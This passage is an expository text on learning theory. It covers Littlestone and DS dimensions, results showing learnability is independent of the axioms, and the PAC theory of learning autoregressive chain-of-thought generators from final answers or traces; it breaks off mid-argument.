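All the guarantees so far rely on random inputs. In the 1980s, Nick Littlestone studied learning when an adversary chooses the inputs, and he described it as a game. In each round, the adversary chooses an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the correct label. The adversary doesn't have to choose a true rule in advance, but some rule in the class must fit all the labels revealed so far. The learner tries to make as few mistakes as possible.

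Using a mistake tree, an adversary presents the input at the root, declares the learner's prediction wrong, follows the branch for the other label, and repeats this with the next input. A complete tree of depth d therefore forces d mistakes. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the depth of its deepest complete mistake tree, or infinity if such trees can be arbitrarily deep. It is never smaller than the VC dimension, because a shattered set of d inputs yields a complete tree of depth d in which all nodes at the same level have the same input.

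An infinite class can have a tiny Littlestone dimension. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives as an example the class of rules that each label one real number 1 and all others 0. A learner that predicts 0 until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals the true rule.

Thresholds are much harder to predict in this game. With the points 1 to 1,023, the adversary first asks about 512. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary answers 0, which leaves the labels of 1 to 511 open. If the learner predicts 0, the adversary answers 1, which leaves 513 to 1,023 open. Either way 511 points remain open, and the adversary keeps asking about the middle one. The number of open points falls to 255, 127, 63, 31, 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0, and the learner makes ten mistakes in total. A tree of depth 11 would need 2,048 different rules, and there are only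 1,024, so the Littlestone dimension is exactly 10. On the real line, there is always another point between any two, so the adversary can force a mistake in every round, even though the VC dimension is 1 in both cases.

The same class is easy to learn when the inputs are random. Suppose a learner labels a point 1 only if it has already seen a 1 at that point or further to the right. It makes a mistake in round i only if the new point has label 1 and lies to the right of every earlier point with label 1, which has probability at most 1/i. Over a million random points from any fixed distribution, the learner therefore makes at most about 14 mistakes on average, whereas an adversary can force a million.

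Littlestone also found a learner that never makes more mistakes than the dimension requires, the *Standard Optimal Algorithm*:

1. Keep the set V of all rules that fit the labels revealed so far.
2. For a new input x, split V into the rules that label x 1 and those that label it 0.
3. Predict the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension.

Suppose V has dimension d. The two parts can't both have dimension d, because we could then hang a tree of depth d from each branch below x and get a tree of depth d + 1. The part the algorithm did not choose therefore has dimension at most d − 1. Each mistake moves the algorithm into that part and lowers the dimension by at least one, so the algorithm makes at most d mistakes.

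Even for simple classes, the natural learner is not always optimal. For intervals on a line of m points, a natural learner predicts 0 until it sees a positive example, then finds the interval's two ends by binary search. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, computed the exact Littlestone dimensions and found that for 50,847 of the values of m below 100,000, an adversary can force this learner to make one more mistake than necessary. Their optimal learner avoids the extra mistake but makes more mistakes on average than the natural learner when the inputs are random.

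Randomness gives the learner only limited help, because any learner makes d/2 mistakes on average when the adversary walks down a tree of depth d by fair coin flips. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives the exact value of the best expected number of mistakes, using a probabilistic version of the Littlestone dimension. The game also applies to rules that run for T rounds on their own output, where the adversary chooses the original strings.

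A learner can sometimes guarantee finitely many mistakes even when the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Thresholds on the natural numbers, for example, have mistake trees of every finite depth but none of infinite depth. A learner can predict 1 until its first mistake, at some number x. Only x + 1 thresholds are then possible, and if the learner always predicts with the majority of those still possible, it makes at most log₂(x + 1) further mistakes. The total is finite on every sequence, but no single bound holds for all sequences. Bousquet and colleagues prove that a learner can guarantee finitely many mistakes exactly when the class has no infinite mistake tree. Otherwise the adversary can force a mistake in every round.

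This also explains the exponential rates. If the mistakes always stop, then for a fixed distribution the learner very probably reaches a rule with error zero after some number of random examples. It can split the sample into batches of that size, train on each and take a majority vote. The chance that most batches fail falls exponentially with the number of batches. The batch size needed depends on the unknown distribution, so the learner has to estimate it from the data.

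### More than two labels

Many predictors choose among more than two labels, such as those that name the object in a picture or predict the next word of a text. B. K. Natarajan introduced the first dimension for such tasks in the late 1980s. A class *N-shatters* a set of inputs if we can assign two different labels to each input so that, for every way of choosing one of the two labels for each input, some rule in the class makes exactly those choices. The *Natarajan dimension* is the size of the largest N-shattered set. When there are only two labels, it equals the VC dimension.

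The lower bound for yes/no rules also applies here, since a coin flip can choose between the two labels at each input. *Multiclass Learnability Does Not Imply Sample Compression* (2023) notes that a class must therefore have finite Natarajan dimension to be learnable, however many labels there are. If the number of labels is finite, finite Natarajan dimension is also sufficient. A class with k labels and Natarajan dimension d can label m inputs in at most m^d · k^(2d) ways, and the ghost-sample argument works with this bound. But the bound grows with k, so it places no limit on a class with infinitely many labels.

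With infinitely many labels, some consistent learners can fail even on a learnable class. For each set A of natural numbers that is finite or has a finite complement, let the rule h_A give every number in A the label "A" and every other number the label "none". A good learner predicts "none" everywhere until it sees another label, which identifies the true rule. If it never sees one, examples from A are probably rare, so predicting "none" is rarely wrong. This learner needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε examples. But if the true rule is h_∅, which labels everything "none", another consistent learner could return h_A with A equal to all the numbers it has not seen. That rule fits the sample but is wrong on every new number.

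Natarajan asked in 1989 whether his dimension still decides learnability when there are infinitely many labels. The answer took more than thirty years. It depends on a looser kind of shattering, which Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz introduced in 2014. Write the labels that a rule gives to n inputs as a string of length n. A *pseudo-cube* is a finite, nonempty set of such strings in which every string has, for each position, a neighbour that differs from it in that position only. With two labels, the only pseudo-cube is the set of all 2^n strings. With more labels there are others. Suppose the labels are a, b, c at the first input and p, q, r at the second, and take the six strings

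ap, bp, bq, cq, cr, ar.

Each string has a neighbour that differs only in the first position and another that differs only in the second; for example, ap has neighbours bp and ar. But no two labels in the first position both occur with the same two labels in the second, so these strings have Natarajan dimension 1.

The *Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension* of a class is the largest n for which its rules produce a pseudo-cube on some n inputs. A learner fails on a pseudo-cube for the same reason it fails on a shattered set. If we draw the true string uniformly from the pseudo-cube and reveal every label but one, at least two equally likely strings remain. They differ at the hidden position, so any guess is right with probability at most 1/2. The coin-flip argument therefore applies unchanged, and infinite DS dimension rules out PAC learning.

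Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022) proved the converse in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, so a class with any number of labels is PAC learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite. With m examples, their learner has error of order (d^(3/2) + ln(1/δ))/m, up to logarithmic factors, where d is now the DS dimension. The proof uses *list learning*, in which the learner first narrows the infinitely many labels down to a short list for each input.

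Brukhim and colleagues also showed that the answer to Natarajan's question is no, by constructing a class with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension. Their smaller example covers a surface with 54 triangles and colours the 27 corners with three colours, so that every triangle has one corner of each colour. Each triangle is a string of length 3 whose labels are its corners. Crossing an edge into the next triangle replaces exactly one corner, so the triangles form a pseudo-cube. The Natarajan dimension is 1 because the surface contains no closed path of four edges whose corners alternate between two colours. For the full result, they used higher-dimensional shapes built by Januszkiewicz and Świątkowski.

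A pseudo-cube must be finite because the lower bound relies on drawing a string uniformly from it. Brukhim and colleagues describe a learnable class of DS dimension 1 in which every rule has a neighbour at every input. The neighbours keep introducing new labels, so no finite part of the class forms a pseudo-cube on two inputs.

All this assumes that each input has a single correct label, but a theorem may have many acceptable proofs. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that accept several labels per input and shows that learnability can depend on whether the training data include all the correct labels or only one per input. In one of its examples, most rules accept the label 1 everywhere, together with either 2 or 3 depending on the input. One exceptional rule accepts 2 and 3 everywhere but never 1. If the training data include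 all the correct labels, the learner needs only one example to know whether to answer 1 or 2 from then on. If they include one correct label per input, and it is never 1, the learner cannot rule out the exceptional rule. The class is not learnable from such data, because answering 1 is always wrong under the exceptional rule, and choosing between 2 and 3 is a coin flip on new inputs under many of the others.

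### Tasks that no dimension can characterise

To prove that a VC, Natarajan, DS or Littlestone dimension is at least d, it is enough to exhibit finitely many inputs and finitely many rules. Ben-David, Hrubeš, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability can be undecidable*, found a learning problem that no dimension of this kind can settle, because the standard axioms of mathematics do not determine whether it is learnable.

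In this problem, an unknown distribution puts all its probability on finitely many numbers between 0 and 1. The learner sees m draws and must name a finite set of numbers that has probability at least 2/3. It must succeed with probability at least 2/3, and the same m must work for all such distributions. Returning the sample doesn't work, since the distribution may be spread over far more than m numbers.

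If the inputs were natural numbers, the learner could return all numbers up to the largest one in the sample. This fails only if all m draws miss an upper portion of the distribution that has probability above 1/3. The chance of that is at most (2/3)^m, which is below 1/3 after three draws. For inputs between 0 and 1, however, infinitely many numbers lie below any positive input.

Whether a similar trick exists depends on how large the set of real numbers is. The continuum hypothesis holds that no infinite size lies strictly between that of the natural numbers and that of the reals. If it is true, we can again order the numbers between 0 and 1 so that each has only countably many predecessors, and fix a list of each number's predecessors. The learner takes the last example in this order, x. Every example that differs from x is on x's list, and the learner finds the one furthest down, y. It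 returns x and all the numbers on x's list up to and including y. This finite set contains the whole sample but depends on only two of the examples. With m draws, the chance that the set for a fixed pair of examples has probability below 2/3 and still contains the other m − 2 draws is at most (2/3)^(m−2). There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so 20 draws are enough.

The axioms are also consistent with infinitely many sizes between the natural numbers and the reals, and then no m works. Any successful learner would yield, for some k, a procedure that turns each set of k numbers into a finite set, such that among any k + 1 numbers, some k produce a set containing the remaining one. Take an infinite set Y smaller than the whole interval. Applied to numbers from Y, the procedure produces no more numbers than Y has, so some x in the interval is missing from its output. Given x and any k numbers from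 Y, the procedure must therefore produce one of those k numbers from x and the other k − 1. With x fixed, this gives a procedure for Y that needs only k − 1 numbers. Repeating this k times, with ever smaller infinite sets, ends with one finite set that contains every member of an infinite set, which is impossible.

The difficulty arises because a learner may be any function. Hart (2019) argues in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* that no algorithm solves this problem in any case. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, prefers to call such results "independent" of the axioms and to keep "undecidable" for questions that no computer program can answer. Even yes/no rules are affected by undecidability in this second sense. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that no general method can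 determine whether a given class is PAC learnable. The VC dimension is still the correct criterion, but it may be impossible to compute.

Independence from the axioms can also arise in problems much closer to ordinary classification. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) considers learners that see only positive examples and must return a rule in the class. The class it uses has VC dimension 2. It contains all single points and, for a very large set A, the sets that consist of A and one of infinitely many extra points. Two different examples from A establish that the true rule contains A, but not which extra point it contains. A randomised learner picks one of many extra points at random and is unlikely to pick one that adds much error. A deterministic learner has to vary its pick with the sample, and whether it can do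 so well enough depends on the size of A in a way that the axioms do not settle.

A task can lack a counterpart to the VC dimension for reasons unrelated to the axioms. One example is learning a probability distribution. The learner knows a class of distributions, sees draws from one of them and must return a distribution that gives every event a probability within ε of its true one. Lechner and Ben-David (2023) proved in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* that no dimension determines which classes of distributions are learnable in the way the VC dimension does for classes of yes/no rules.

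In their construction, each draw is 0 with probability 1 − η and otherwise comes uniformly from an unknown subset of {1, …, n}. If η = 0.08 and n is four million, a learner can come within 0.08 without any data by answering "always 0", but it needs at least a million draws to come within 0.01 with probability 6/7. Combining infinitely many such classes, with η shrinking to zero and n growing, gives a learnable class, because for any ε only finitely many distributions differ from "always 0" by more than ε. But if n grows fast enough, the number of draws needed rises faster than any given function of 1/ε.

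A dimension with whole-number values would give only countably many upper bounds on the number of draws, one function of 1/ε for each value. Some function eventually exceeds every one of these bounds, and some learnable class needs even more draws than that function. This cannot happen with yes/no rules, because a class that is learnable to error 1/8 at high confidence has finite VC dimension, and the number of examples then grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

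Lechner and Ben-David also rule out a criterion that only separates learnable from unlearnable classes, without giving the number of draws, if it is a list of conditions that all hold for the unlearnable classes and no others, and each condition can be verified from finitely many members of a class. For each k, let H_k contain the mixtures with η = 1/k for all n. This class is unlearnable, so it meets the k-th condition, and finitely many of its distributions are enough to show it. The union of these finite sets over all k meets every condition, so by the criterion it should be unlearnable. Yet for any ε, all but finitely many of its members are within ε of "always 0", so it is learnable. Hanneke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about tasks with no limit on the number of correct labels.

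Lechner and Ben-David (2024) acknowledged in *Inherent limitations of dimensions for characterizing learnability of distribution classes* that these arguments left one possibility open, a criterion that uses a separate dimension for each level of accuracy. The fat-shattering dimension for real-valued functions varies with scale in this way. At scale γ, it is the largest number of inputs at which the functions can lie at least γ above or below chosen levels in every combination. In *No Scale Sensitive Dimension for Distribution Learning*, Lechner and Ben-David (2026) proved that no combinatorial dimension of this kind characterises the learnability of classes of distributions either.

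## One next-token rule, three learning tasks

A language model writes its answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. It computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) formulates this procedure as a PAC-style learning problem.

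### The model

A *next-token generator* f maps every finite string of tokens from a finite set to one token in that set. Given a prompt x, we compute f(x), append it to x, apply f to the longer string, and continue until there are T new tokens, where T is the *generation length*. The new tokens are the *trace*, also called the chain of thought, and the last of them is the *final answer*. Generation is deterministic, so a generator always produces the same trace from the same prompt.

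Joshi and colleagues fix T in advance and note that one can pad shorter traces with an extra token so that all have the same length. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) allows any stopping rule that eventually ends every trace, such as stopping at a special end token.

The learner is given a set F of generators, called the *base class*, that contains the unknown true generator. F determines two more classes. For each f in F, the *trace class* contains the function that maps a prompt to the whole trace f generates, and the *final-answer class* contains the function that maps a prompt to only the last token of that trace. We assume from here on that the tokens are 0 and 1. The generators and the final-answer functions are then yes/no rules, so the base class and the final-answer class each have a VC dimension. For T = 1, all three classes are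 the same.

For a small example, we can use a class from Hanneke and colleagues. Each generator in it stores an infinite sequence of bits. If the current string is the beginning of that sequence, the generator outputs the next bit of the sequence, and otherwise it outputs 0. Take the generator whose sequence begins 011010, the prompt 01 and T = 4:

| Step | Current string | Next token |
|---|---|---|
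| 1 | 01 | 1 |
| 2 | 011 | 0 |
| 3 | 0110 | 1 |
| 4 | 01101 | 0 |

The trace is 1010 and the final answer is 0. The prompt 00 is not the beginning of the stored sequence, and no further tokens can change that, so its trace is 0000 and its final answer is also 0.

### What the learner sees and what it must predict

The same base class gives three learning tasks. Each asks for the usual PAC guarantee, for every distribution of prompts and every true generator in F. The tasks differ in what the training examples contain and in what counts as a correct prediction:

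| Task | Training label for the prompt 01 | Prediction for a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer learning | 0 | the last token |
| Trace-supervised learning | 1010 | the last token |
| Full-trace learning | 1010 | the whole trace |

Most papers call final-answer learning "end-to-end" and trace-supervised learning "CoT learning". In full-trace learning, the prediction for a prompt counts as wrong if any of its tokens is wrong. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) measures error this way and points out that guarantees for whole traces and for final answers can differ.

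A learner could also see only final answers and have to predict traces, but Hanneke and colleagues doubt that this task is useful. The final answers may not determine the traces. In the example, the final answer 0 for the prompt 01 is compatible with every trace that ends in 0.

The training labels in the example also differ in how much they reveal. The learner can conclude from the trace 1010 that the stored sequence begins 011010. The generator would have output 0 first if the sequence did not begin with the prompt 01, so the initial 1 shows that it does, and the remaining tokens are the bits that follow. The final answer 0 shows only that either the sequence does not begin with 01 or its sixth bit is 0.

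For every base class and every T, trace-supervised learning needs no more examples than either of the other two tasks. A final-answer learner can solve the trace-supervised task by deleting all but the last token of each training trace. A full-trace learner also solves it if we keep only the last token of each trace it predicts. Whenever that token is wrong, the trace counts as wrong, so the error on final answers is at most the error on traces. Neither change affects the number of examples needed.

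The converse of either implication does not follow from the definitions alone. Nor does either of final-answer learning and full-trace learning imply the other by definition, because a final-answer learner never predicts the intermediate tokens and a full-trace learner relies on training data that the final-answer task does not supply.

### Why trace-supervised learning is not ordinary PAC learning

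Final-answer learning is ordinary PAC learning of the final-answer class. Li shows that full-trace learning also fits the PAC format if we treat each complete trace as one label. With T binary tokens there are 2^T possible labels, so this is a multiclass problem with finitely many labels, and the Natarajan dimension of the trace class determines whether it is learnable. If traces can have any length, the number of labels is infinite and the DS dimension determines learnability instead.

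In the trace-supervised task, each training prompt is labeled with a string of T tokens, but the prediction for a new prompt is a single token, so the task doesn't fit the ordinary PAC format. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) describes this as a mismatch between the training and test objectives.

The mismatch undermines the coin-flip argument, in which the training examples reveal nothing about the labels of unseen inputs. For example, there are sixteen generators whose stored sequence is 0000, followed by four arbitrary bits and then only zeros. With T = 4, the final answers to the prompts 0, 00, 000 and 0000 are the fifth, sixth, seventh and eighth bits of the sequence. The final-answer class shatters these four prompts, so a learner that has seen the answers to three of them can only guess the fourth. But the trace for the prompt 0000 is these same four bits, so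 one training example with this trace reveals all four answers.

How much a trace reveals depends on the prompt. For the prompt 0, the trace is 000 followed by the fifth bit, so it reveals no more than the final answer does. Two base classes can also have the same final-answer functions but different traces, which reveal different amounts. Joshi and colleagues therefore stress that trace-supervised learnability depends on the base class and T, not just on the final-answer class.

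Joshi and colleagues get around the mismatch by bounding the error on whole traces, which is never smaller than the error on final answers. This gives upper bounds on the number of examples needed. This method can't show that trace-supervised learning is hard, because a learner may get the final answers right without being able to reproduce the traces.

### The same rule at every step, or a different one

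In the model of Joshi and colleagues, the generator is *time-invariant*, meaning that the same f produces every token, just as a language model uses the same weights throughout. They developed it in contrast to the earlier, *time-dependent* model in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023). That model has a separate class of rules for each step, and the true rules h₁, …, h_T consist of one rule from each class, in any combination. The learner sees complete traces and has to get every token right.

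Malach's learner trains a separate rule for each step. A training trace supplies the correct string before every token, so each step is an ordinary PAC problem. If m(ε, δ) examples are enough for any one step, then m(ε/T, δ/T) traces are enough for all T steps. Each rule has error at most ε/T, except with probability at most δ/T, so the total error over the T steps is at most ε, except with probability at most δ.

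This argument uses each rule's error on correct strings, but at test time a rule receives the tokens that earlier rules produced. The two ways of counting errors give the same result for whole traces, because the first wrong token in a generated trace always follows a correct string. Rules that make no mistakes on the correct strings therefore generate the correct trace.

If every step has VC dimension d, combining Malach's bound with the optimal PAC rate gives a number of traces of order T(d + ln(T/δ))/ε. With the dimension and tolerances of the earlier half-plane example, this expression rises from about 152 for one step to about 24,400 for a hundred steps, again times an unspecified constant.

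Joshi and colleagues note that linear growth in T is unavoidable when the rule can change at every step. To see why, suppose each prompt encodes a step s between 1 and T and a number i between 1 and d. Each rule in the base class depends only on the prompt. It gives arbitrary labels to the d prompts that share one particular value of s, and labels every other prompt 0. No rule can give the label 1 to two prompts with different values of s, so the base class has VC dimension d.

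Now let the rule at step t have the favourite value t. The trace of a prompt with value s is then 0 everywhere except possibly at step s, where it contains an arbitrary bit. Each of the Td prompts has its own unknown bit, so by the coin-flip argument the learner needs on the order of Td/ε examples. If a single rule generates all the tokens, it has only one favourite value, so at most d prompts have unknown bits.

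With a time-invariant generator, every token in a trace is an example of the same rule. A sample of m traces contains mT such examples, although those from the same trace are not independent. Joshi and colleagues used this to replace the factor T with ln T for learning from traces, and later work removed the dependence on T.

A time-invariant generator can still behave differently at different steps. In Malach's model all prompts have the same length n, so a single generator can determine the step from the length of the current string and apply h_t to strings of length n + t − 1. Such generators form a base class to which the theory of Joshi and colleagues applies. But labels for strings of different lengths are independent, so the VC dimension of this class is the sum of the dimensions for the T steps, which is Td if each step has dimension d. The factor T therefore remains, now as part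 of the VC dimension of the base class.

### When the final answers are easier than the rule

Joshi and colleagues prove that applying a rule repeatedly can make it easier to learn. For every D, they construct a base class of VC dimension D whose final-answer class has VC dimension 0 when T = 2.

A slightly simplified version for D = 1,000 uses a list of 1,000 strings of 12 bits. The i-th string consists of a 1, the number i written with ten binary digits, and another 1. For every way of labelling the list, the base class contains the generator that gives each string on the list its label and outputs 0 on every other string. The base class therefore shatters the list, so its VC dimension is at least 1,000. It can't be larger, because the class has only 2^1000 generators.

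Now apply such a generator twice. If the prompt is on the list, the first token is its label. The string then has 13 bits and is no longer on the list, so the second token is 0. If the prompt is not on the list, the first token is 0. The string now ends in 0, whereas every string on the list ends in 1, so the second token is again 0. (Without the 1 at the end of the listed strings, appending a 0 to a shorter prompt could produce a string on the list.)

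The final answer is 0 for every prompt and every generator, so the final-answer class contains a single function, which a learner can predict without any examples. Learning the base class itself requires at least 500 examples. With fewer, for every learner there is a distribution and a generator for which the learner's error is at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/7.

The same construction separates full-trace learning from the other two tasks. The trace of a listed prompt is its label followed by 0, so predicting the trace is exactly as hard as predicting the label. A generator that gives every listed prompt the opposite label would get every final answer right but the trace of every listed prompt wrong. The same holds for larger T, because all tokens after the first are 0.

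If the list is infinite and consists of 1, 01, 001 and so on, the base class has infinite VC dimension, but the final answer is still always 0 when T is at least 2. Hanneke and colleagues built another class with infinite VC dimension, for which even learnability from traces depends on whether T is odd or even.

### Which dimension, and of which class?

The final-answer class is different from F, so the collapse does not contradict the fundamental theorem. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), the VC dimension of F measures the difficulty of the single-step problem, while the VC dimension of the final-answer class characterises learning from final answers. For full-trace learning with binary tokens and fixed T, the Natarajan dimension of the trace class plays the same role. The trace-supervised task is not PAC learning of either the final-answer class or the trace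 class, so no standard dimension applies to it directly.

The VC dimension of F doesn't exactly determine the dimension of the final-answer class. The latter can fall from any value to 0, as in the collapse, and it can also rise, though Joshi and colleagues show that it is at most of order T times the VC dimension of F. A trace always contains the first generated token, which is the generator's value on the prompt. On any set of prompts, the trace class therefore distinguishes at least as many generators as F does, so it can't collapse in the way the final-answer class did.

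## Learning from final answers alone

Final-answer learning is ordinary PAC learning of the final-answer class, so the fundamental theorem applies. T therefore affects the number of examples needed only through the VC dimension of that class. Let d_T be this dimension for generation length T, and let d be the VC dimension of the base class F, so that d₁ = d. d_T can be far smaller than d, as in the earlier collapse to a single function. The remaining question is how large d_T can become as T grows when d is finite.

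For a finite base class F, d_T is at most log₂|F| for every T, because each generator has one final-answer function and the final-answer class therefore contains at most |F| functions. With a class of that size, a consistent learner needs at most ln(|F|/δ)/ε examples, whatever T is. For infinite classes, Joshi and colleagues count labellings instead of generators.

### At most linear growth

To find the final answer of a generator f on a prompt x, we apply f to x, then to x with one more token, and so on up to x with T − 1 more tokens. The added tokens depend on f, but only 1 + 2 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1 strings consist of x followed by fewer than T tokens, and f's labels on these strings determine its final answer on x. For m prompts, f's labels on fewer than m·2^T strings determine all m final answers.

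By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, F can label that many strings in at most (em·2^T/d)^d ways. If the final-answer class shatters the m prompts, there must be at least 2^m ways, so

2^m ≤ (em·2^T/d)^d, or equivalently m ≤ d(T + log₂(em/d)).

The logarithm on the right grows much more slowly than m, so m is at most of order dT. The number of reachable strings is exponential in T, but only its logarithm enters the bound on m. For d = 1, the lemma allows at most n + 1 labellings of n strings, and the condition becomes 2^m ≤ m(2^T − 1) + 1. This allows at most 6 prompts for T = 4 and 106 for T = 100.

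The same counting argument works for any finite set of tokens. With k possible tokens instead of two, there are on the order of m·k^T reachable strings. The Natarajan dimension replaces the VC dimension, and the bound on the number of examples gains a factor of ln k. If the tokens are real numbers, infinitely many strings are reachable after a single step, so the argument no longer works. Joshi and colleagues show that in this case a real-valued counterpart of the VC dimension can be finite for the base class and infinite for the final-answer class.

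They had hoped that applying the same generator at every step would avoid a factor of T, and they call the linear dependence "extremely disappointing". In the worst case, a fixed generator has almost no advantage over one that changes at each step. If the generator may change, the m current strings can be labelled in at most π(m) ways at each step, where π is the growth function of F. Over T steps, this gives at most π(m)^T combinations of traces, so the VC dimension is at most of order dT ln T, only a logarithmic factor above the bound for a fixed generator.

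### Classes that reach the linear bound

For every D and T, Joshi and colleagues construct a base class with VC dimension D whose final-answer class has VC dimension exactly DT. Take D = 2 and T = 3. Each generator stores six bits b₁, …, b₆, and there are six prompts x₁, …, x₆ of equal length. The prompts form two groups, one with odd and one with even numbers. From a prompt, the generator first outputs the first two bits of the prompt's group and then the bit that belongs to the prompt itself:

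| Prompt | Trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | b₁ b₃ b₁ | b₁ |
| x₃ | b₁ b₃ b₃ | b₃ |
| x₅ | b₁ b₃ b₅ | b₅ |
| x₂ | b₂ b₄ b₂ | b₂ |
| x₄ | b₂ b₄ b₄ | b₄ |
| x₆ | b₂ b₄ b₆ | b₆ |

The six final answers can take any combination of values, so d₃ is at least 6. It can't be larger, because there are only 2⁶ generators. The first tokens, by contrast, contain just two different bits.

For the base class to have VC dimension 2, it must not shatter a larger set of longer strings either, such as x₅ followed by 1 and 0. The generator therefore outputs 0 if the tokens after the prompt differ from the ones it would have produced. If it outputs 1 on a longer string, the tokens after the prompt must be bits of the generator. For any two strings from the same group, an output of 1 on one determines the output on the other, so a shattered set can contain at most one string from each of the two groups.

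With D = 10 and T = 100, the VC dimension rises from 10 for a single step to 1,000 for the final answers. By the coin-flip argument, every learner that sees only 500 final answers has an expected error of at least 1/4 for some generator in the class.

This class is built for one value of T. The class of infinite bit sequences from Hanneke and colleagues reaches d_T = T for every T, although its single-step VC dimension is only 1. Each generator in that class stores one infinite sequence, outputs the next bit when given a beginning of that sequence, and outputs 0 on any other string.

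The class can't shatter two strings in a single step. Shattering them would require some generator to output 1 on both. Both strings would then be beginnings of that generator's sequence, so the longer would start with the shorter followed by a 1. Every generator that outputs 1 on the longer string would therefore also output 1 on the shorter, which rules out the labelling with 1 on the longer and 0 on the shorter.

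For T = 4, the class shatters the prompts 0, 00, 000 and 0000, as we saw earlier. To get the answers 1, 0, 1, 1, for instance, we store a sequence that begins 00001011:

| Prompt | Trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0001 | 1 |
| 00 | 0010 | 0 |
| 000 | 0101 | 1 |
| 0000 | 1011 | 1 |

Four steps take the generator past the end of the longest prompt, to bits that none of the prompts contains. The class can't shatter five prompts. If it did, some generator would answer 1 on all five, so they would all be beginnings of one sequence and have different lengths. The longest would then be at least four bits longer than the shortest and would contain the shortest prompt's final answer, so all generators that answer 1 on the longest would agree on the shortest. With the prompts 0 and 00000, for example, the answer to 0 is the fifth bit, and a generator can answer 1 on 00000 only if that bit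 is 0, so no generator answers 1 on both. The same argument gives d_T = T for every T.

### Every rate between constant and linear

Hanneke and colleagues found that almost any pattern of growth between these extremes occurs. They call a function r with positive whole-number values a *monotone-subadditive rate* if it never decreases and if r(S + T) ≤ r(S) + r(T) for all S and T. Doubling T then at most doubles r(T). Examples are T itself, the square root of T rounded up, written ⌈√T⌉, and a constant. For every such rate there is a base class with finite VC dimension for which

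r(T) ≤ d_T ≤ r(T) + r(1) ≤ 2r(T)

holds for all T. If r(1) = 1, the base class has VC dimension 1 and d_T equals r(T) exactly.

To obtain the rate ⌈√T⌉, we restrict the bit-sequence class to sequences whose 1s are widely spaced. Let N = {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, 26, …} be the set of values of T at which ⌈√T⌉ goes up by one. For every subset A of N and every shift s ≥ 0, the new class contains the generator whose sequence has 1s exactly at the positions s + a with a in A. These generators all belong to the bit-sequence class, so the VC dimension for a single step is still 1.

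For T = 10, the members of N up to 10 are 1, 2, 5 and 10, so we use four prompts of 1, 2, 5 and 10 zeros. With the shift s = 10, every sequence begins with at least ten 0s, so each prompt is a prefix of every sequence. Ten steps after a prompt of t zeros, the generator outputs the bit at position 10 + t, which is 1 exactly when t is in A. The sixteen subsets of {1, 2, 5, 10} give all sixteen labellings of the prompts, so d₁₀ is at least 4, which is ⌈√10⌉.

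Suppose the class shattered five prompts. Then some generator would answer 1 on all of them. As before, the prompts would be beginnings of that generator's sequence, with lengths that differ by less than ten, so their final answers would be five 1s within ten consecutive positions of the sequence. The 1s sit at shifted members of N, so some ten consecutive numbers would contain five members of N. But the gaps in N keep widening, so no ten consecutive numbers contain more members than the numbers from 1 to 10 do.

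The construction works for any rate with r(1) = 1 if N consists of the values of T at which r increases. Between u + 1 and u + T there are r(u + T) − r(u) members of N, and subadditivity says that this is at most r(T). Different choices of N lead to very different values of d_T, even though all of these base classes have VC dimension 1:

| Members of N | Rate | d_T for T = 4 | for T = 100 | for T = 10,000 |
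|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 17, … | ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 1 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 1, 2, 5, 10, 17, … | ⌈√T⌉ | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, … | T | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the expression (d_T + ln(1/δ))/ε ranges from about 112 in the first row to about 200,000 in the last. One cannot tell where a base class falls in this range from its VC dimension alone.

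When a rate r starts at c = r(1) > 1, we combine c copies of such a class. One copy acts only on strings that begin with 01, the next on strings that begin with 001, and so on. Generation only appends tokens, so each prompt stays with the same copy, and the VC dimensions of the copies add up. If each copy has the rate r(T)/c, rounded up, the total is at least r(T) and exceeds it by less than c. The factor of 2 in the theorem comes only from this rounding.

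The two conditions on r are sufficient but not necessary. In the collapse, for example, d_T falls from 1,000 at T = 1 to 0 at T = 2, which no monotone rate does.

### No dimension for sublinear growth

For some base classes d_T grows linearly in T, and for others it grows more slowly. Joshi and colleagues asked what determines this difference. One answer would be a dimension of the base class that is finite exactly when d_T is *sublinear*, meaning that d_T/T tends to zero. Hanneke and colleagues proved that no such dimension exists, except for ones that merely restate the question.

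Without the proviso, one could define a class's dimension as 0 if d_T grows sublinearly and infinite otherwise. This "dimension" would separate the two kinds of class perfectly, but a value of 0 would give no limit on d_T for any particular T. A finite VC dimension, by contrast, gives a number of examples sufficient for learning at each ε and δ. Hanneke and colleagues therefore require, for each finite k, a bound B(k, T) that is sublinear in T and satisfies d_T ≤ B(k, T) for every class of dimension k and every T.

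Suppose a dimension with such bounds existed, and number its finite values 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are only countably many bounds, so we can design a rate that breaks each of them at some point and is still sublinear:

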